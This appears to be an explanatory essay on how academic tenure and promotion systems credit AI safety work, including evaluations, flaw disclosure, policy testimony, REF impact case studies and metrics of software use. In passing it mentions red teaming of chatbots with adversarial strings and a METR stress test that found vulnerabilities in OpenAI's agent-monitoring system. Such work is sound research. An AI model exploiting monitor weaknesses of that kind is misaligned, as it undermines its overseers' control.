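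Financial ties to AI companies can complicate a tenure case. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors regardless of their findings, while Transluce is taking no payment for its embedded pilot. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A professor who evaluates a company whose grants her laboratory depends on might fail to meet that standard, and a sceptical colleague could raise the same objection when she comes up for tenure.

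### Credit for reporting a flaw

Much red teaming uses products that anyone can buy, so researchers sign no testing contract and need no approval to publish. They must still accept the company's terms of use, and the company may close their accounts or threaten legal action if it thinks they have broken those terms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asked AI developers to protect good-faith safety research from account closures and legal action. A dispute with a large company is perhaps riskier for an assistant professor than for a tenured one, because losing access halfway through a study may leave her without a paper for her tenure dossier.

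Computer security has an older procedure for such findings. A researcher reports a vulnerability privately, the company fixes it, and a public notice describes the problem and often names the person who found it. Many vulnerabilities also receive a stable reference number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

OpenAI follows part of this practice for vulnerabilities in its systems. It aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, investigates its severity, and asks the researcher not to publicize the details while it works on a fix. The company's security contact file links, under acknowledgements, to a "hall of fame" for people who report problems. It directs reports of AI safety issues to separate channels.

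Reporting through a bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws, can restrict publication further. The developer requilence emailed OpenAI about a vulnerability instead of using its bounty portal because, by his account, the portal required researchers not to share information about a finding even after OpenAI had fixed it. This is one person's reading of the terms, but an academic has reason to check them before submitting anything, since she could be paid for a finding and then be unable to publish it.

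*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) sought to adapt the security model to AI. It called for standardized flaw reports, broad company disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a way to share reports among everyone affected. Sharing matters because a weakness in one company's model may also exist in others, as the Carnegie Mellon group found in 2023 when it tried its strings of characters on several chatbots. A flaw in a model's behaviour may have no clean fix, so a rule that forbids publication until the company fixes it could keep it secret indefinitely.

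A standardized report would help a tenure candidate by establishing what she found, when she found it, and which models had the flaw, much as an archived release documents software. It would not establish that the finding was important. A hall-of-fame entry is even weaker evidence because it lists her name among many others without explaining what anyone discovered.

Promotion rules differ in how much credit they allow for such disclosures. The Colorado Springs department counts refereed publications, so a disclosure adds nothing to her total until she turns it into a paper. At Virginia, she could argue that a company's decision to change its product was evidence of impact. A finding that revealed a general weakness in language models would also fit the Computing Research Association's category of empirical contributions. A report of a misconfigured server would fit less well, even if the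 company valued it.

A report published by a respected evaluator may offer a middle course between a journal article and a company's thanks. METR lists an October 2026 report on three weeks of stress-testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents, during which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities. If a professor and a graduate student had done the same work, a signed report would make their contribution much clearer than the company's thanks would, even if no journal had accepted it.

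### Technical reports, preprints and position papers

An evaluator who has permission to publish still has to decide where. A technical report can go online as soon as it is ready, which is useful when the model it describes may soon be obsolete. The organization that issues the report may ask outsiders to review it, but a promotion committee cannot assume that it was reviewed.

Computer scientists often post such work on arXiv, a repository that checks submissions but does not fully peer-review them. On 31 October 2025, arXiv tightened its practice for computer science review articles, which survey existing work, and position papers, which argue for a view about what a field should do. *Attention Authors* (2025) explains that a journal or conference must now peer-review and accept these papers before authors submit them to arXiv. Moderators previously accepted them at their discretion, according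 to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*.

The reason was a flood of low-effort papers written with generative AI. 404 Media quotes arXiv's complaint that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". Language models had made a survey with a hundred references easy to write, and arXiv's volunteer moderators had to spend time reading the results.

The change affects AI safety researchers because they often write papers that survey risks or argue about how companies or governments should respond. An evaluation report with new results is neither a review nor a position paper, so its author should still be able to post it. But if she uses the same results mainly to argue for a new testing regime, she may have to wait months for a conference's decision before she can post the paper, and a position paper about a proposed law could easily appear too late to influence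 the debate.

arXiv's peer-review requirement for computer science position papers modestly helps tenure candidates who list them. A paper posted since November 2025 should already have passed peer review, so a reader has less reason to dismiss it as something anyone could upload. The author can still post an unreviewed version on her own website, although fewer people may find it there.

Major machine learning conferences have begun to provide the venues that position papers need, as the datasets track did for benchmarks. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) opened a position paper track in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. ICML also asks authors to begin their titles with the word "Position", so a committee member reading a CV will notice what kind of paper it is. Some members will respect a careful argument that changed how others did research, while others will see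 it as an opinion piece.

arXiv began to rely more heavily on peer review just as some university leaders were questioning it. On 5 and 6 November 2025, less than a week after arXiv's announcement, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences held a meeting on promotion and tenure with the Open Research Community Accelerator. Palissery (2026), in *Modernizing Academic Appointment and Advancement*, reports that some participants doubted whether peer review was the most effective way to evaluate scholarly achievement. Their concern was that work such as standards, dashboards and databases often falls outside it.

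The two positions conflict less than they seem to. arXiv needed to filter thousands of texts by strangers, and relying on peer review done elsewhere was a convenient way to do it. A tenure committee has many months to assess one candidate, so it has time to ask whether a standard works or whether people rely on a database. Palissery does not say how many participants shared the doubt, and the meeting summary gives no agreed replacement for peer review.

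One of the meeting's examples suggests an alternative to peer review. New technologies may undergo clinical validation, meaning tests of whether they work, without being peer reviewed. The closest equivalent for an AI evaluation is for a second group to run the same test and get the same result. A committee could give that considerable weight even if neither group had published in a journal, but the second group can run the test only if it has access to the same model.

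## Testimony, advisory roles and government service

Even if a company has removed some findings from an evaluation report, a tenure committee can assess the rest as research, but policy work may contain no new findings. A professor who testifies about AI risk mostly explains what researchers already know, and one who helps a regulator write a rule contributes a few sentences to the regulator's text. Universities usually count both activities as service.

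### Why advice usually counts as service

Legislators want a clear account of a subject in a few minutes, preferably from someone whose name they recognize, and rarely ask for new knowledge. Nobody reviews the testimony beforehand, and a professor may be invited as much for her university as for her work. Members of an advisory panel usually write one document together after private discussions, so an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. WPI's rules and the Computing Research Association's guidance both reflect this view.

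Publishing an analysis is the surest way to get research credit for policy work. Suppose an assistant professor publishes a study of how AI companies decide that a model is safe enough to release, then presents it to a legislative committee. The study still counts as research, and the testimony is evidence that people outside her field want it. If she testifies without writing the study, her colleagues have only a transcript to judge.

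It also helps if the candidate's service had a traceable effect, such as a legislature adopting a reporting threshold she proposed and the bill's sponsor confirming its origin in writing. That effect alone is more likely to make her service look distinguished than to get it counted as research. Virginia's "translation" criterion is an exception because it includes policy engagement in the research criteria.

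Laurie Leshin told the National Academies workshop that the University at Buffalo had updated its promotion and tenure policies in 2024 to count civic engagement as research and to broaden the pool of external reviewers. The broader pool makes the first change more useful. If testimony can count as research, the dossier needs a letter from someone qualified to judge it, who may work in a ministry or a legislature.

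### What international relations scholars think counts

Researchers in international relations, the branch of political science that studies dealings between states, have used surveys to examine this problem. The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) Project at the College of William & Mary has surveyed scholars in the field every two to five years since 2004, according to its *Faculty Survey Methodology*.

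Maliniak, Peterson and Tierney (2018), in *Policy-Relevant Publications and Tenure Decisions in International Relations*, analysed the 2014 American survey of people at US universities, colleges and professional schools who taught or published on political issues that cross borders. Of the 4,123 people identified, 1,620 (39%) replied. Respondents rated seven other kinds of publication against an article in a top peer-reviewed journal, which counted as 100. They gave one rating for what each kind was worth at their own institution at the time of a tenure decision, and another for what the discipline should make it worth.

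On average, respondents estimated that their institutions valued a policy report for a government agency, international organization or foundation at slightly more than 50, and thought it should be worth about 75. They estimated the value of an opinion piece or magazine article at slightly more than 25, and thought it should be worth more than 33. Respondents thought their institutions undervalued books and book chapters too, but the gaps were wider for reports, opinion pieces and blog posts.

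These values are better evidence of which work scholars want to reward than of how many reports would make up for a weak tenure case. Respondents thought a post on a leading blog should be worth 26, but Maliniak and colleagues doubt that most of them would prefer a candidate with four more blog posts to one with another top article.

Tenured and untenured scholars largely agreed about how much policy reports count now and how much more they should count. Scholars who called their research applied described current practice much as those who called theirs basic did, but the applied group wanted policy publications to count for more. Scholars who regularly did consulting thought these publications already counted for more than their colleagues believed. They have a stake in the answer, but they may also have seen more cases where policy work helped.

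Respondents outside the major research universities reported higher values for every kind of publication than those at research universities did, and they saw little or no gap between how much each kind counted and how much it should. Respondents at the research universities wanted every kind to count for more. Within those universities, schools of international affairs gave policy work more credit than political science departments did. Their deans also gave it more credit than the chairs of leading departments did, though the difference was smaller. *Policy School Deans Want It All*, which reports the survey of deans and chairs, also describes some surprising overlap between the two groups. A scholar of AI governance with offers from a policy school and a computer science department might therefore ask each how it would treat the same government report.

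Maliniak and colleagues suggest that the low value placed on policy work at leading universities may be a "shared misperception". If most professors privately favour policy work but believe their colleagues do not, each will warn junior colleagues away from it and expect referees to discount it. The norm could then survive with few supporters, and publicizing the survey might weaken it.

The survey fits this explanation but does not establish it. One question was about the respondent's own institution and the other about the whole discipline, so the answers are only partly comparable. Respondents may also have described their universities' rules accurately, in which case the rules would have to change as well as the beliefs. Maliniak and colleagues acknowledge that professors may not vote the way they answer surveys, and they recommend experiments to test this.

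The question's relevance to AI safety is also limited because it covered only publications. Nobody rated testimony, service on an advisory panel or government employment. A policy report is the closest equivalent, but unlike those activities, it gives a committee something to read. Computer scientists may also be less used to policy work than scholars who study government.

International relations scholars work with government despite receiving limited credit for it. Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues surveyed them in *The Cult of the Relevant* and found that policy engagement was pervasive. Academic incentives may have more influence on what these scholars write than on whether they engage. Fewer than 9% of the 7,792 peer-reviewed articles in the TRIP database contained explicit policy recommendations, compared with 41% of 1,477 articles in the magazines *Foreign Affairs* and *Foreign Policy*.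 Scholars who leave recommendations out of a journal article may later give them to officials in a form that counts as service.

### The sociologists' criteria

The American Sociological Association examined how tenure committees could judge public work fairly. Its report, *What Counts?* (McCall, Hetland and colleagues, 2016), deals mainly with opinion pieces, blogs and social media, but also covers policy briefs and testimony to Congress. The report is based on a subcommittee's judgement rather than a survey.

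McCall and colleagues proposed three sets of criteria. The first concerns the type of content. A piece may present the author's own research, summarize a field, explain an issue, offer an opinion or apply research to a practical problem. A committee might rank original research highest, but they thought that accurate use of other people's research could be just as valuable to the public. They suggested asking simply how well the piece is grounded in the discipline's research and theory. By that standard, a professor who fairly summarized other people's evidence for legislators would have done scholarly work.

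The quality of policy work depends on the standards of its audience as well as those of the discipline. A one-page policy brief has to address the right officials, use current figures and state practical implications, all of which a journal article may omit. Learning to write such briefs takes time that a tenure candidate could have spent on research.

As evidence of impact, McCall and colleagues recommended letters from people the work had affected, including policymakers, and suggested that committees could treat these letters as a kind of post-publication peer review. They acknowledged that policy changes have many causes. A candidate's account of how a change followed her criticism of a policy is weak evidence, since the change might have come anyway. A letter from an official who took part in the decision would be much better.

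They also warned that public work adds to the demands on already overworked people and tempts researchers to choose topics for their media appeal. It can also expose people, particularly women and members of minorities, to harassment or even job loss. They did not want to mislead junior faculty about what would earn tenure.

The subcommittee let departments choose whether to add public engagement as a fourth category or recognize it within research, teaching and service. A fourth category makes the work easier to find, but it helps only if the rules also set its weight. The report gave two examples of universities that already included such work. Virginia Tech put outreach publications in a dossier section headed by professional service, and the University of Minnesota spread them across honours, publications and service.

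Other disciplines took up the problem at about the same time. The American Anthropological Association (2017) issued guidelines to help tenure committees assess new and public forms of scholarship. One member of the sociologists' subcommittee wrote in The Conversation's *Should writing for the public count toward tenure?* that faculty evaluations rarely consider articles for the popular media. If that is right, the guidelines were responding to a widespread practice.

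### The British impact case study

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in rewarding research for its effects on policy, but the money goes to universities rather than individual academics. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) grades each university's research by subject. Its results, last published in May 2022, help determine how about £2 billion of public money is distributed each year. British universities stopped offering new academics North American-style tenure in the late 1980s, so lecturers pass probation and later apply for promotion.

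In the 2029 exercise, research outputs will count for 55% of the score, the research environment for 20%, and engagement and impact for 25%, according to the general guidance, REF 2029 (2025). Universities earn the 25% entirely through impact case studies, which document how research changed something outside academia. In December 2025, the REF team published separate impact guidance, REF 2029 (2025), on what a case study contains, and warned that small revisions were possible. The team finalized all its guidance in November 2026.

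| Part of the case study | Length | What the university provides |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | About 100 words | The specific change that the university is claiming |
| Underpinning research | About 600 words, plus up to six references | What the research found, who did it and when |
| Details of the impact | About 1,500 words | How the research led to the change, who benefited and when |
| Corroboration | Up to ten sources | Documents or people outside the university who can confirm the claims |

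Expert panels grade the case for reach and significance. Imperial College London's *Engagement and Impact* defines reach as the extent and diversity of the people who benefit, and significance as how far their outcomes have improved. REF 2029 (2026) announced that the REF's four main panels had agreed on shared criteria for the first time in November 2026. This should help AI safety, because a case about AI regulation could come from computer science, law or philosophy.

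The research must have made a "distinct and material contribution", meaning that without it the change would not have happened or would have been much smaller. If the panel is not persuaded, the case gets no grade. Effects on other academics do not count, so a benchmark that a thousand researchers use has no impact in this sense until somebody outside academia, such as a regulator, relies on it.

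Testimony and advisory roles qualify only if the university can show that the researcher's appointment, or the specific advice she gave, drew "materially and distinctly" on research done there. If a lecturer's study finds that developers' tests miss a certain kind of failure, and a regulator requires a better test after hearing her evidence, her university can cite the study and ask the regulator to confirm the connection. If she had spoken only from general expertise, her testimony would not qualify.

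Most case studies are based on conventional publications. Digital Science's *REF readiness* reports that 6,045 of the 6,361 cases submitted in 2021 (95%) included publications that the company could identify in its database. The 2029 rules treat every type of research output equally, so software or a dataset could support a case too. They also drop the requirement that the underlying research reach two stars on the REF's four-star scale. The REF team considered this requirement burdensome and unfair to valuable local research.

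The REF also has procedures for handling confidentiality, which is a problem for academics who evaluate unreleased models. A university can submit a case that contains confidential information if the organization concerned agrees, and a confidential report can serve as the underlying research. Panel members sign confidentiality agreements, and the university can keep all or part of the case out of the published results. For classified government work, the REF can appoint assessors with security clearance.

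### What the academic gains from it

A department with 30 full-time staff submits three case studies, and each accounts for about 8% of its overall score. It also submits dozens of papers and other outputs, none of which can count for nearly as much. A department that hopes to use a lecturer's policy work in a case study therefore has a reason to give her time for that work and to mention the possible case study when she applies for promotion.

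However, the REF does not grade her, and no rule obliges her university to reward her. The 2029 exercise moves further away from assessing individuals. A case study lists the staff who did the research. It may also acknowledge students, technicians and others who helped bring about the impact, but panels do not assess those acknowledgements.

If she moves, only her old university can submit the impact of the research she did there. This gives her less bargaining power than the 8% suggests, although her old department may need her help to explain what happened and find the officials who can confirm it.

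The timetable is also too slow for many early-career academics. Universities submit by November 2028 and get results in December 2029, and those results affect funding from the academic year 2030–31. A lecturer who advised a ministry in 2021 could wait eight years for a grade. She also can't tell her head of department how much funding the grade will bring. Christopher Smith, the government's choice to run the main English research funder, told a parliamentary committee that he expected a simpler formula to replace the current one when the results appear, according to Times Higher Education's *Incoming Research England chief eyes simpler REF-funding link*.

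A more direct form of support for policy work in England is about to end. Innovate UK's *Research England confirms university funding changes from 2027-28* reports the closure of the Policy Support Fund and two other funds, which together provided £390 million over six years. Universities can still spend their general research funding on policy work, but policy work will have to compete with their other activities for that money.

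### An international report and a European code

The *International AI Safety Report* is one example of policy work that can appear in a dossier. It began with the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025 under Yoshua Bengio's direction. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage them, but makes no policy recommendations.

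The report is easy to recognize as scholarship because it is public, open to criticism and full of references. It belongs in Boyer's category of integration. Credit for it is hard to divide, because one contributor may have spent months writing a chapter while another sent comments on a draft. Databases of policy citations might show that a government relied on the report, but not who wrote the relevant page.

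The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has clearer effects but resembles research less. It helps AI companies meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts, many of them academics, led the groups that drafted it, and the European Commission published the final version in July 2025. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on identifying and assessing risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code.

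The chair of a drafting group could show a tenure committee a passage the group wrote and name companies that have promised to follow it. Few academic papers have such a visible effect. But hundreds of participants shaped the wording through several rounds of comments, so it may not reflect what she thinks the evidence supports. To claim research credit, she could publish a paper explaining the evidence for a particular requirement or testing whether companies changed their behaviour after signing.

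Some of the vice-chairs, such as Anka Reuel at Stanford, were still doctoral students. The code may help them get a first academic job, but it would be most of a decade old by the time a tenure committee met. Committees often focus on work done since appointment, so a later paper or a continuing advisory role would probably be more useful.

### Leave for a government institute

Full-time government work reduces a scholar's research output more than an afternoon of testimony does. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked at the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from April 2024 until 17 January 2025. In his talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) described how Stanford lent him to the government while he was on sabbatical. US law allows outside bodies, often universities or foundations, to pay for people who work as federal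 employees.

The arrangement suited an institute that Congress had never specifically funded. Reich joked that one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. He helped launch an international network of AI safety institutes with ten initial members, but he had little room for projects of his own. He considered staying but left, partly because the institute's future was uncertain and partly to use the rest of his sabbatical for other work before he returned to full faculty duties in September.

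Reich was already an established professor, and an assistant professor would find it hard to do the same. She might not have a sabbatical, and nine months without publications would take up a large part of her probationary period. The institute mainly produced tests of AI models and agreements with the companies that made them. A team produced both, and some of the results were sensitive, so she might return with little that a referee could read.

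Extra time before the review would help, and the additional year that Virginia can grant for heavy public service would cover an absence as long as Reich's. Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a common route from universities into federal agencies, can last two years, so a candidate who took the full term would still be a year behind unless the leave stopped the tenure clock. Some referees may expect more papers from a candidate who has had longer to write them, so the letter inviting their opinion should explain how she spent the time.

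She would be wise to settle these matters in writing before she goes, including whether the university will treat any of the work as research. She should also get a letter from her supervisor before leaving the agency. By March 2025, less than two months after Reich's departure, the institute's first director had also left. A candidate who waited four years for her tenure review might find nobody still there who remembered her work.

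The REF creates a different problem for a British academic who joins the UK AI Security Institute. Her university can claim the impact of her research only if she did it while on the university's staff. If she divides her week between the university and the institute, it needs to be clear which employer each project belongs to.

### Objections to giving more credit

A common worry is that credit for policy work would reward advocacy. A professor who campaigns for an AI law might be granted or denied tenure because of her politics. Committees can reduce this risk by judging how well she used the evidence and ignoring which side she took. McCall and colleagues accept that public writing often has to take a position and ask that research support that position. The *International AI Safety Report* avoids the problem more completely by making no recommendations. A witness may find this harder,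 because a legislator who asks whether to vote for a bill will want an answer.

Rewarding impact can bias assessment towards the winning side. If two professors give equally careful evidence for and against a bill and it passes, only the one who supported it can point to a law. The REF's definition of impact is broad enough to help the opponent, since it includes changes in awareness and understanding and the prevention of harm. But it is still much harder to convince a committee that one witness stopped a bad law than to point to a clause the witness influenced.

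A writer on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva makes a more basic objection. He does policy research and would like to be paid more for it, but he argues that nobody should reward a flawed study because a policymaker found it convenient. He is right, and this is a good reason to ask different people about quality and use. Officials can confirm that they relied on a study, while academic referees judge whether it was reliable. The REF has weakened its check on quality by dropping its two-star threshold, although the work must still meet its definition of research. A tenure committee has no reason to do the same, since it has the whole study and months to read it.

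Advisers can also lose their independence. An academic who hopes to be invited back may soften her criticism, and the officials who write in her support will tend to be those who liked her advice. If the university pays her salary, as Stanford's loan of Reich allowed, that removes one source of pressure, but she still depends on the agency for access. The committee can ask for a letter from someone who opposed her recommendations and check whether she has published anything unwelcome to the agency.

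Influence on policy is also hard to prove, because it often passes through conversations that nobody records. The REF accepts that the route from research to policy can be indirect, but it requires outside corroboration and audits some cases. Even so, a skilful writer can make a modest contribution sound decisive. Simon Green, a pro vice-chancellor at the University of Salford, made a similar point about the REF's statements on research environment. In Times Higher Education's *Fears over ‘polishing’ of REF statements spark audit calls*, he described a natural tendency to put the best possible spin on things and said that misrepresentation would be hard to prove.

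A university deciding on one person can check claims more carefully than a national exercise with thousands of cases. It can call the official whose mind the professor's testimony reportedly changed. If she remembers the testimony and can say how the rule would have differed without it, her account is better evidence of influence than a polished narrative. If she cannot, the testimony may still have been good service, and the published study behind it can still count as research.

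## Showing use, and showing the candidate's own share

A professor needs evidence that others use her work and that she was responsible for an important part of it. A university can't contact everyone who has run her benchmark, as it could contact an official who heard her testimony, so its committee has to rely on figures such as citations and downloads. Puebla and colleagues observe that faculties have few resources for using such figures responsibly. Even an accurate figure describes the whole project, which she may have built with thirty other people.

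### Seven measures of use

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses | How it can be too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of the accompanying paper | Publications that list the paper as a reference | Users who name the tool without citing anything | Self-citation, and authors who cite the idea but never ran the tool |
| Direct citations of software or data | References to the released files themselves | Most users, who cite the paper or nothing | A group can cite its own releases |
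| Downloads | Requests for a copy of the files | Copies that a company or laboratory passes around internally | Automated systems fetch the same files again and again |
| Repository stars | Accounts that clicked a button on GitHub | Users who never visit the page | Merchants sell stars |
| Dependent projects | Other software that needs the library in order to run | Researchers who run the library directly | Anyone can publish trivial packages that require it |
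| Company model reports | Results that a developer chose to publish | Tests that the developer kept private | A developer may favour tests on which its model does well |
| Policy documents | Published documents that cite the work | Briefings and unpublished drafts | Advisers can cite themselves, and documents copy one another's references |

### What citations leave out

Tenure committees are most familiar with citations, but researchers often use software without citing it. *Software in the scientific literature* (Howison and Bullard, 2015) examined 90 randomly selected biology articles and estimated that only 31% to 43% of software mentions included a formal citation. Many of the others gave only the software's name, or its name and the maker's address, as a biologist might for a microscope. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026) adds that the sample contained 286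 mentions and that about a third of the articles mentioned no software.

Later studies have found no improvement. *Understanding progress in software citation* examined one software mention in each of 210 articles from a collection of coronavirus research, all from 2016 or later. Only 18% were formal citations, and most of those cited a paper about the software or its scientific results. Three mentions cited the software itself, none with a permanent identifier. Different subjects and sampling methods may partly explain the gap between 18% and the earlier estimate. But *Don't mention it* also reports, as a preliminary result, that more than half the mentions in its post-2015 sample gave only a name, about 19 percentage points more than Howison and Bullard had found.

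Asking for citations seems to help only a little. In the coronavirus sample, 56% of the programs had a citation request somewhere online, but only 13% of the mentions followed one. None of the programs had a CITATION.cff file when the researchers looked in August 2021. These files have since become easier to find on GitHub, so the result may be out of date.

Indexes lose some of the citations that researchers make. Mockus describes a 2023 study in which Schindler and colleagues found that Semantic Scholar, a free index of research papers, had dropped 22.9% of direct references to software and attached wrong details to about 16% of those it kept. Schindler (2025) blames the formats that bibliographic data providers use to store software citations. A candidate who reports only the index's total could therefore leave out some of her best evidence.

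Text mining, in which a program searches the full text of papers for software names, can find informal mentions. The largest collection of mentions found this way covers about 20 million articles. According to *The software space of science* (2026), the collection's makers grouped 1.12 million different names into 97,600 programs, so "sklearn" and "Scikit-learn", for instance, count as one.

Matching a name to the right program is much harder than finding the name. Mockus reports that *Don't mention it* checked samples from such collections by hand and found that 23% to 46% of the supposed mentions were not software, and that 65.4% of the automatic links to code repositories led to the wrong program. For example, Ecosyste.ms' *Papers* credits a package called Biology with mentions in 311 papers, most of which were presumably about biology, although people had downloaded the package only 22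 times in the previous month.

Dataset makers face a similar problem, since users often cite the paper that introduced the data or just name the dataset. A safety researcher with a few dozen citations can read each citing paper, note whether its authors ran the tool or used the data, and attach the list to her dossier. A committee can verify a list like that but has little way to check a total from a database.

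### Downloads, stars and dependent projects

A download count can be hundreds of times larger than a citation count, and a reader from another field may mistake it for the number of users. Package registries, which distribute software, count requests for files. Many software projects rerun their tests whenever someone changes the code, and each run may fetch every library again, so one busy project can generate thousands of downloads a month. Download counts can also understate use, because a company may download a library once and give copies to hundreds of employees.

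The download logs of PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, can partly separate installations by hand from automated ones. The standard installer flags downloads when it seems to be running in an automated build, but it does not recognize every build system. A candidate can subtract the flagged downloads and report the remainder as an upper limit on installations by hand.

GitHub stars, which users click to bookmark or praise a project, are easier to buy. Merchants sell them in batches, usually of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns: accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else, and clusters of at least 50 accounts that starred the same group of projects within short periods.

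The search flagged about 6 million stars as suspect. He and colleagues then looked for projects that had more than 50 suspect stars in a single month, making up more than half of that month's total. Suspect stars also had to make up over 10% of the project's stars overall. This left 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign to inflate their popularity. In July 2024, the worst month, they made up 16.66% of projects that gained at least 50 stars.

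The researchers could not prove that any particular star was fake, but two checks support the method. It detected 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign, and 90% of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample. Most of the flagged projects seem to have been short-lived and meant to trick people into downloading malware. Among those still online, AI projects were the largest group after spam and malware, and many of the AI projects held the code for academic papers.

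A few fake stars are not evidence that a candidate cheated, since fake accounts also star popular, legitimate projects to look normal. Tenure is a high-stakes decision, and He et al. advise against using stars alone for any such decision.

Even genuine stars are a weak measure of how much other software relies on a project. Mockus compared stars with the number of dependent projects and found a rank correlation of 0.36 (0 means no relation, and 1 means both measures rank the projects identically). A package with nearly the most dependents could have one-hundredth as many stars as a package that fewer projects used.

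Dependent projects are a useful check on GitHub stars because they show that someone has built on the code. Hao He and colleagues found 738 registered packages linked to suspected fake-star campaigns, and about 70% of them had no other package depending on them. But having few dependents is weaker evidence of low use for an evaluation library, because researchers mostly run it directly. Mockus describes a similar pattern in the biomedical tools GSVA and MAST, which each had 2,000 to 3,000 mentions in papers but ranked below the median in a network of dependencies. Two general-purpose packages ranked in about the top 1% of that network, although each had only two mentions.

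The number of projects that depend on a piece of software does not track its citations closely either. Mockus found a correlation of 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when he matched projects to the papers that named them, and 0.13 when he used the papers that projects listed for themselves. The result depends on the matching method, so a candidate should not offer one measure as a substitute for another.

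### The end of Papers with Code

Benchmark makers lost a public record of use in July 2025, when Meta closed Papers with Code. The site linked machine learning papers to their code and kept leaderboards, each for one combination of task, dataset and metric. A leaderboard showed who held the top score and with what code, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026). A tenure candidate who had made a benchmark could use its leaderboard as a list of groups that had run it.

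The site was large, though its exact size is unclear. Coursera, citing one of the site's creators, gives more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. The number of papers is probably an early count, because *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (Brown, Slaughter and Weber, 2025) used 129,615 pairs of papers and repositories collected from the site in late 2024.

Outsiders could consult the leaderboards for evidence of use without relying on the candidate's own list. The record was incomplete, though, because someone had to enter each result, as on a wiki, and the site could not show tests that companies kept private.

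The old address now leads to a page of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. An archive of the data is still available, so a candidate can document results up to the closure, but she has to collect later ones herself. CodeSOTA offers its own leaderboards as a replacement. A Hugging Face employee, posting as nielz_r, is rebuilding the service with AI agents that read papers, and he checks the results himself. He has started with high-impact papers that he knows have top scores, so a benchmark for an obscure safety problem may not be added until later.

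### Company reports and policy documents

A result in a company's model report can be strong evidence that a safety benchmark matters. For example, OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 included results on TruthfulQA and RealToxicityPrompts. Citation indexes may not cover such reports, so the candidate should save the relevant page and its date.

A company's report may not explain what the company did with a benchmark result. It could have delayed a release because of a poor score, or added the benchmark to a table because its competitors had. A letter from someone on the company's evaluation team could explain how the result was used. If recent reports omit the benchmark, that is ambiguous too, since companies drop tests that every model now passes.

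Citations in policy documents need similar care. A regulator may cite a benchmark paper in a footnote without relying on the benchmark, and one that uses it every month may never publish anything about it. The candidate should quote the passage that cites her work and say whether she helped to write the document. If she contributed to an international report that cites her own paper, she can list the citation, but it isn't independent evidence. The British practice of asking an outside body to corroborate each claim would also help.

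### Dividing the credit

In most machine learning papers, the first author did the largest share of the work and the last author led the group. An assistant professor is often the last author on her best papers, with her doctoral students first, and the Colorado Springs rules take this into account. But some fields list authors alphabetically, and a reader can learn almost nothing about someone's share of the work from a name in the middle of a list of twenty.

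CRediT, the Contributor Role Taxonomy, gives more detail. It is a standard list of 14 roles that many journals ask authors to use:

- conceptualization, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis, investigation and data curation
- writing the original draft, reviewing and editing, and visualization
- supervision, project administration, resources and funding acquisition

A journal can also let authors mark a role as lead, equal or supporting. Without these labels, the person who designed a library and the person who fixed one function may both appear under "software". The list describes work on a particular publication. Data curation includes maintaining data for later reuse, but no role clearly covers several years of software maintenance after the paper appears.

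A repository's history partly fills that gap by recording who made each change and when. Brown and colleagues compared such records with author lists, using a model they trained to match the names on papers with GitHub accounts. They analysed 19,900 papers that had between 3 and 11 authors and whose code had stopped changing within 90 days of publication. On 28.6% of the papers, at least one contributor to the repository matched no author.

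That figure overstates how many people missed out on authorship. Brown and colleagues checked 200 of the unmatched contributors by hand and judged that about 39% were not authors. About 30% were authors whom the model had failed to match, and the rest were unclear. Some of the non-authors had made only small changes and did not deserve authorship.

The same study shows why a committee should not measure a professor's share by counting commits. About 70% of first authors had committed code, compared with 9.7% of middle authors and 7.6% of last authors. A professor who designed an evaluation and supervised the student who programmed it may not appear in the commit history.

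Commit counts are also easy to distort, because one programmer may commit every small correction separately while another commits a month's work at once. The counts can also include commits made by coding agents. Mockus cites a survey of public repositories in which, among projects that had adopted agents, the agents' share of commits rose from 1.6% to 6.7% in one quarter. Discussions of proposed changes are often better evidence, because they can show who found a flaw in the design and who decided how to fix it.

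Committees should also be careful when comparing candidates by h-index. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each. Brown and colleagues found that, among researchers with similar numbers of publications, those who had committed code for all of their papers in the dataset had an h-index about 62% lower than those who had never committed code. Much of this gap could reflect seniority, since students write code and established professors supervise. Among people who were usually first authors, the gap was about 22%, and those who coded only occasionally had a higher h-index than those who never did.

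A contribution statement can draw on all these records and add what they leave out. It should name decisions as well as tasks, including who thought of the measurement, who chose the test cases, and who found that the first version gave wrong answers. Collaborators tend to remember their own work best, so the shares they claim in separate accounts may add up to more than 100%. The main contributors are safer if they agree on one text while the work is recent and use it in all their dossiers.

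### Humanity's Last Exam

These methods are hardest to apply to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, preprint) has hundreds of authors. An organizing team of 22 comes first, with four people marked as co-first authors and three as senior authors, followed by dataset contributors, late contributors, auditors and "rolling" contributors.

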